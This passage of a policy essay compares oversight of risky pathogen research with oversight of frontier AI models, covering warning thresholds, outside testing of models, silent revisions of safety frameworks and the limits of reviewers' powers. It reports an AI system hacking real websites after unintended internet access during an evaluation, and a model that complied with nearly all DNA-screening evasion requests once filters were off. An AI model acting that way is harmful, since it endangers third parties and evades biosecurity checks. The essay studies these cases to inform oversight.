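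Anthropic's 2023 policy had a buffer meant to make tests give warning well before a model became dangerous. The company dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it could not predict capabilities precisely enough. In the same revision, it turned a threshold for autonomous AI into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests and faster preparation of safeguards. In its current policy, Anthropic also suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for AI research. Google DeepMind sets alert levels for its tests, which a model should reach before the full threshold.

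Warning levels have problems too. A model that saves people time on a harmless exercise may not save them time on a weapon, and 10 days is as arbitrary as any other figure. If the levels are too low, every new model will cross them and staff will stop taking them seriously. A company could also revise an inconvenient warning level, as it can revise a threshold, but it would have to do so in public, and outsiders could see exactly which number had changed.

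The response should also be proportionate. If a model reaches only one level, the company might just run a larger trial. If it reaches two or three together, the company might apply stricter filters. If the first warning required withholding the model, the company would have a strong incentive to set the level so high that no model would reach it.

### When the model does the work alone

OpenAI's "critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity raises a different difficulty, because the tests for that rating don't compare a person who has the model with a person who doesn't. A model with tools reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

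Comparing users' success rates with and without the AI would produce odd results for a system that works alone. Suppose the system succeeds in 40% of its attempts, whoever starts it. A novice who could never succeed without it gains 40 percentage points, while a professional who already succeeds 35% of the time gains only 5. The system performs equally well for both, so their gains differ only because of what they could do before.

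The comparison also leaves out the number of attempts. The professional might have time for five attacks a year, with 1.75 expected successes. If the system can make 500 attempts in that time, it would have 200 expected successes, more than a hundred times as many, even though the chance of success per attempt has barely changed.

An AI may also cause harm without an attacker. Mowshowitz reports that during one of Anthropic's evaluations, its AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that this led to it hacking real websites in three incidents. Nobody had set out to harm those sites, so it makes no sense to ask how much the model increased an attacker's ability to harm them.

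For such systems, a developer can measure how often the model succeeds when someone gives it a stated goal, against which defences, with what access and at what cost. A success in a realistic test proves that the attack is possible, even without a control group. Failures prove much less, because a model that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate as high as 14%. Even at 1%, an attacker who ran the model 50 times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The cost of a run therefore matters nearly as much as the success rate.

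A developer can still assess the marginal risk of an autonomous model by comparing the expected harm with and without its release, but uplift to a person stops being informative. Uplift will probably remain a useful measure for longer in biology, where somebody usually has to do the laboratory work. However, OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology already includes a model that completes the whole cycle without human intervention, which an uplift trial could not test for.

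## Who reviews, when, and with what power

Staff at AI companies usually decide whether their own company's model has crossed a threshold. In American biology, the scientists who want to do the work and the agency that wants to fund it have usually made the first decision. The United States has rebuilt its oversight of risky research several times since the bird flu dispute of 2012. Each revision changed the criteria but left several weaknesses in who applied them.

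### American oversight after 2012

The next big change followed laboratory accidents. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed they had killed. In July, researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government cold room. That autumn the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), NIH identified 21 projects or awards with experiments covered by the pause.

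During the pause, NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study risks and benefits. Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with natural strains, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories to calculate how often accidents would happen. The NSABB had no such study when it voted on the bird flu papers. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new or enhanced properties, was risky enough to need extra review. It also asked the government to consider overseeing such work regardless of who paid for it.

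The health department (HHS) set up its review in 2017, but only for research that its own agencies funded. By September 2022 the review group had examined three proposals, all on influenza. It approved two, which were projects from 2013 that the pause had interrupted. It found the third acceptable with extra precautions, and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. Few scientists propose such work, so three may not be too few. But the group could examine only what funders sent it, so nobody outside the funding agencies could tell how many it should have seen.

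GAO published its criticisms on 18 January 2023, and nine days later the NSABB (2023) met to discuss its own. The board thought the definition of a dangerous pathogen was too narrow, because a virus had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent to qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* compares the two sets of recommendations. Both bodies wanted clearer rules on which proposals to refer, more openness and more attention to privately funded work. The board takes up questions at the government's request, so it could not have chosen to raise these points earlier. HHS first asked it in January 2020 to evaluate the policies, then revised the request in 2022.

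The 2024 policy addressed some of the criticism, and agencies had until May 2025 to implement it. On 5 May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it, and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH suspended the affected projects in June. The replacement policy took more than 14 months.

### What is in force in late 2026

Under the US Government's July 2026 policy, a scientist who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the project is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the scientist's institution certifies the answer. If the project might meet the definition of such research, a committee at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits, and the new national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. Agencies cannot fund projects that meet the definition.

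The new body has duties and powers that the 2017 group lacked. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work raises no concern. A scientist who makes a false statement can lose current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

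But the body may not be working yet. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set it up and until 17 November to issue guidance, and it is unclear whether they met either date. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension continues until both the body and the guidance are in place. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused. The US government has therefore kept all the disputed projects stopped for well over a year without judging them individually.

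Scientists have given the policy a mixed reception. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear its vague wording will make it harder to know what the government will fund.

### Reviewing a finished product

The NSABB saw the bird flu papers after the experiments were over, when its only options concerned publication. The policies since 2017 have moved the main decision to the funding stage, where a refusal is less disruptive. But reviewers at that stage have to predict what an experiment will produce, so the 2026 policy also requires scientists to stop and report within 24 hours if their work unexpectedly meets the definition. The policy leaves publication mostly to journals, whose editors "could consider" a stricter review.

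Outside testers usually get access to an AI model at about the same stage as the NSABB saw the bird flu papers. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity group, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, when the model was already trained. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model with different safeguards, including one without any. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the written test of virology troubleshooting, compared with 21.6% for experts and about 58% for GPT-6 Astra. It did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at a task that required an AI agent to evade DNA order screening. SecureBio found no distinct step up in biological ability.

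The most important finding was that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test when OpenAI's separate filters were switched off. Earlier models had refused every request under the same conditions. In some cases Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although the same help might also have worked for the dangerous one. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters.

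Every version had always refused with the filters on, so the fault would not have exposed ordinary users to the danger. It would have mattered if someone had bypassed the filters, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a customer it wrongly trusted. The repair is a real benefit of outside testing, but it is weaker evidence that the model now refuses similar requests in general, because SecureBio reports the improvement on the same test that had revealed the problem.

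The test also showed how little time outsiders get. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, and only a week with the updated versions. That was enough to fix a fault in the model's refusals, but not to run a laboratory uplift trial.

### Who decides what needs a review

Under the 2017 framework, funders had to refer any proposal that they "reasonably anticipated" would involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen. GAO found no standard for what that phrase meant. One expert told GAO that some people could read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". HHS and CDC officials agreed that the phrase needed clarifying. NIH officials thought it was clear enough, although the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance on how to interpret it.

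All three referrals also came from that institute. It told its staff to refer doubtful cases, and there is no evidence that it hid anything. But a funder that has judged a proposal worth supporting has a reason to see it as safe, and a missed referral leaves no record that others could check.

The 2026 policy still begins with the scientist's own answer. Audits are an improvement, but they cover at most a quarter of the negative answers in a year. If those are chosen at random, a wrong answer has at least a three-in-four chance of not being audited. The threat of losing five years of funding may still deter scientists from lying, but it does less to prevent honest mistakes, because people who are sure their work is harmless don't expect an audit to prove them wrong.

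AI companies have even more control over what outsiders review. OpenAI decided whether to invite SecureBio, when to give it access and which versions to supply, although SecureBio chose its own methods. No US federal rule required a test. Anthropic's leaders help decide whether the redactions in a Risk Report are significant enough to require outside review.

Under the conflict-of-interest rule for federal advisory boards, members should leave the room if an issue could affect their interests, or appear to (NSABB, 2023, minutes of the January meeting). If an AI company applied this rule to decisions about its own models, hardly anyone on its staff could take part.

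### What falls outside the rules

American oversight of biology mostly depends on federal funding. The 2026 policy goes a little further than its predecessors by requiring institutions that receive federal funds to also report risky projects that somebody else pays for. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and the policy acknowledges that stopping all such work would take a new law. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* criticizes new rules on screening DNA orders for the same gap.

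Lists of dangerous agents also leave gaps, because new pathogens can be hard to add. CDC keeps a list of pathogens that laboratories may hold only if they register and accept inspections. Officials told GAO that adding a newly emerged virus such as SARS-CoV-2 would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories with paperwork during a pandemic. The law lets the department waive those requirements in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days.

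Neither kind of rule does much about AI models. Tom Inglesby, the biosecurity expert who had objected to the horsepox paper, pointed out in a LinkedIn post that no US government policy required developers to assess their models for biological risks to national security. Gounder quoted the post in September 2026 and added that no law required Anthropic to build the filter that caught some of the scientists in its misuse report, or to publish the report.

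Voluntary safeguards also vary widely between developers. Only twelve had published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies made commitments on severe risks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from academic researchers that developers of specialised biological models often release them without even basic safety assessments. Some of these developers are university groups, which have no department for testing misuse and would fall outside a law that covers only large companies. A rule based on company size makes sense for general-purpose models, because only rich companies can train the most capable ones, but even a small biological model may be dangerous.

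### Reasons that outsiders cannot see

HHS did not tell the public who sat on its review group or how the group applied its criteria. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and that publishing details of the reviews could reveal scientists' unpublished ideas. Both concerns are legitimate, but the department could have described the members' expertise without naming them. The secrecy prevented GAO from judging whether the group had the right experts. In January 2026 GAO reported that HHS had still not carried out the 2023 recommendations.

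AI companies disclose much more. They publish their thresholds, test results and at least part of their reasoning. But they can rewrite the thresholds, and outside readers may not notice.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this happens. The study compared consecutive versions of safety frameworks and looked for changes to individual commitments. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, how strongly it bound the company or what a test result would require. Zhu then checked whether somebody who read only the company's own explanation of the revision would learn of the change. The companies had explained eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes:

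| What the company's explanation told readers | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that something of this kind had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

By the strict measure, which combines the last two rows, 64% of the changes were silent. These figures leave out xAI, which revised its framework four times without explaining any of the changes.

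About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, 70% of the weakened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had referred to doubling the earlier rate of progress. The company removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access, but changed this to say it may do so at its discretion. It did not include the change in its list of changes.

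Weakening a commitment can be reasonable, since some early promises were impractical. Zhu also draws no conclusion about motive. Staff who write a summary naturally describe the changes they care about most.

The method has some weaknesses. Zhu made the final decisions, and the only independent checks came from Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study. Those models disagreed with Zhu mainly over whether an explanation was full or partial, which affects the 64% figure more than the 30%. The 30% figure is therefore safer to rely on, and even it means that a careful reader of the official explanations would miss nearly a third of the changes.

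A company can easily fix this by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 material changes. Current law does not require marked-up copies. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU's code of practice calls for a changelog that says how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either with a general description. The strict rate was 60% for the three explained revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law had any effect.

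### What outsiders can compel

The 2017 review group could only advise funders, although in the three known cases NIH funded nothing the group had opposed. The 2026 body also makes recommendations to the agencies that set it up. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would go further and create an independent board to approve funding for high-risk research.

Several outside checks on AI companies have appeared within a few months of each other, and they differ greatly in what they can force a company to do.

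| Check | What outsiders can examine | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra | The versions that OpenAI supplied | Nothing |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
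| US government's early access | Top models, up to 30 days before release | Nothing, on paper |
| US export controls | No examination required | Withdrawal of a model |
| European Commission | General-purpose models | Limits on sale in the EU, and fines |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Large developers, once a year | The audit itself |

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The comparison is apt for access, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish. Publication still matters when customers, investors and governments pay attention. OpenAI's four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) began under similar agreements in November. Both arrangements are voluntary, so a company that disliked the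 results could presumably decline to renew them.

The US government has shown that it can stop a release. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" of early access and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In September, Bettelheim and Owens still described the arrangement as voluntary consultation. Both descriptions are partly true, because a company is more likely to volunteer when it knows what the government can do if it refuses.

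This power has the opposite weakness to METR's. The Commerce Department could act within days, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Public documents don't show what result would lead to a withdrawal or whether the government applies the same standard to every company. Export controls also do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

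The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above €500 million in turnover, so it is the relevant one for the leading developers. If the Commission uses these powers, it can obtain evidence that a company would prefer not to share, which no invited tester can do.

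Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. If auditors compare a company's conduct with its published framework, unannounced revisions to the framework become a serious problem because, as Zhu points out, an auditor who reads only the current version treats every unnoticed change as the new standard. A company could then pass each audit while weakening its commitments from year to year.

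### Should companies judge their own models?

Speed is a strong argument for leaving the decision to companies. The American review body for biology has about 90 days to assess a proposal. OpenAI announced the critical cyber rating of GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 77 days later, so a 90-day review that began with the announcement would still have been under way when the second model came out. Slow reviews also delay better safeguards, which new versions often include.

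Companies also have better access. They can test a model throughout training, remove its safeguards to see what it can do, and study how millions of people use it. Their staff know how to get the best performance out of it, and SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on how to do this. An outsider who doesn't know how to use a model well may underestimate the danger. Outside experts can also misread the evidence, as the NSABB's reviewers and others did when they believed Fouchier's virus had killed every ferret it infected.

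These are good reasons to have companies do much of the testing, but weaker reasons to let them make the final decision alone. A company can share its access and expertise with outsiders, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, but it remains the party that profits from a release.

The earlier rule for weighing mistakes shows how much this could matter. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected costs 99 times as much as restricting a harmless one, the developer should act when the chance of danger is above 1%. But those are the costs to everyone. Suppose the company bears half the cost of restricting a harmless model, through lost sales, and only a twentieth of the harm from a dangerous one. The point at which it pays the company to act is then:

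0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05 × 99) = 9%

When the risk is between 1% and 9%, a company that estimates it honestly and follows its own interests will release a model that it should have restricted. More accurate tests would not remove this conflict, because the company and the public could agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. Liability for the harm, or a regulator with the power to intervene, would bring the company's threshold closer to the public's.

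Governments have biases too. Officials, like the custodians of withheld data, have a reason to restrict too much. The suspension of gain-of-function research shows how long a temporary stop can last when nobody has to justify each case. A government that sees AI as a source of national power might instead restrict too little.

Companies also lack some of the information needed to make a decision. They know a good deal about how a model changes the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, but much less about how many people are attempting one. Intelligence agencies may know more about that, so the 2026 policy on biology lets them brief the review body. Early access to AI models could let the US government combine its knowledge of attackers with a company's test results. While the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether this is happening.
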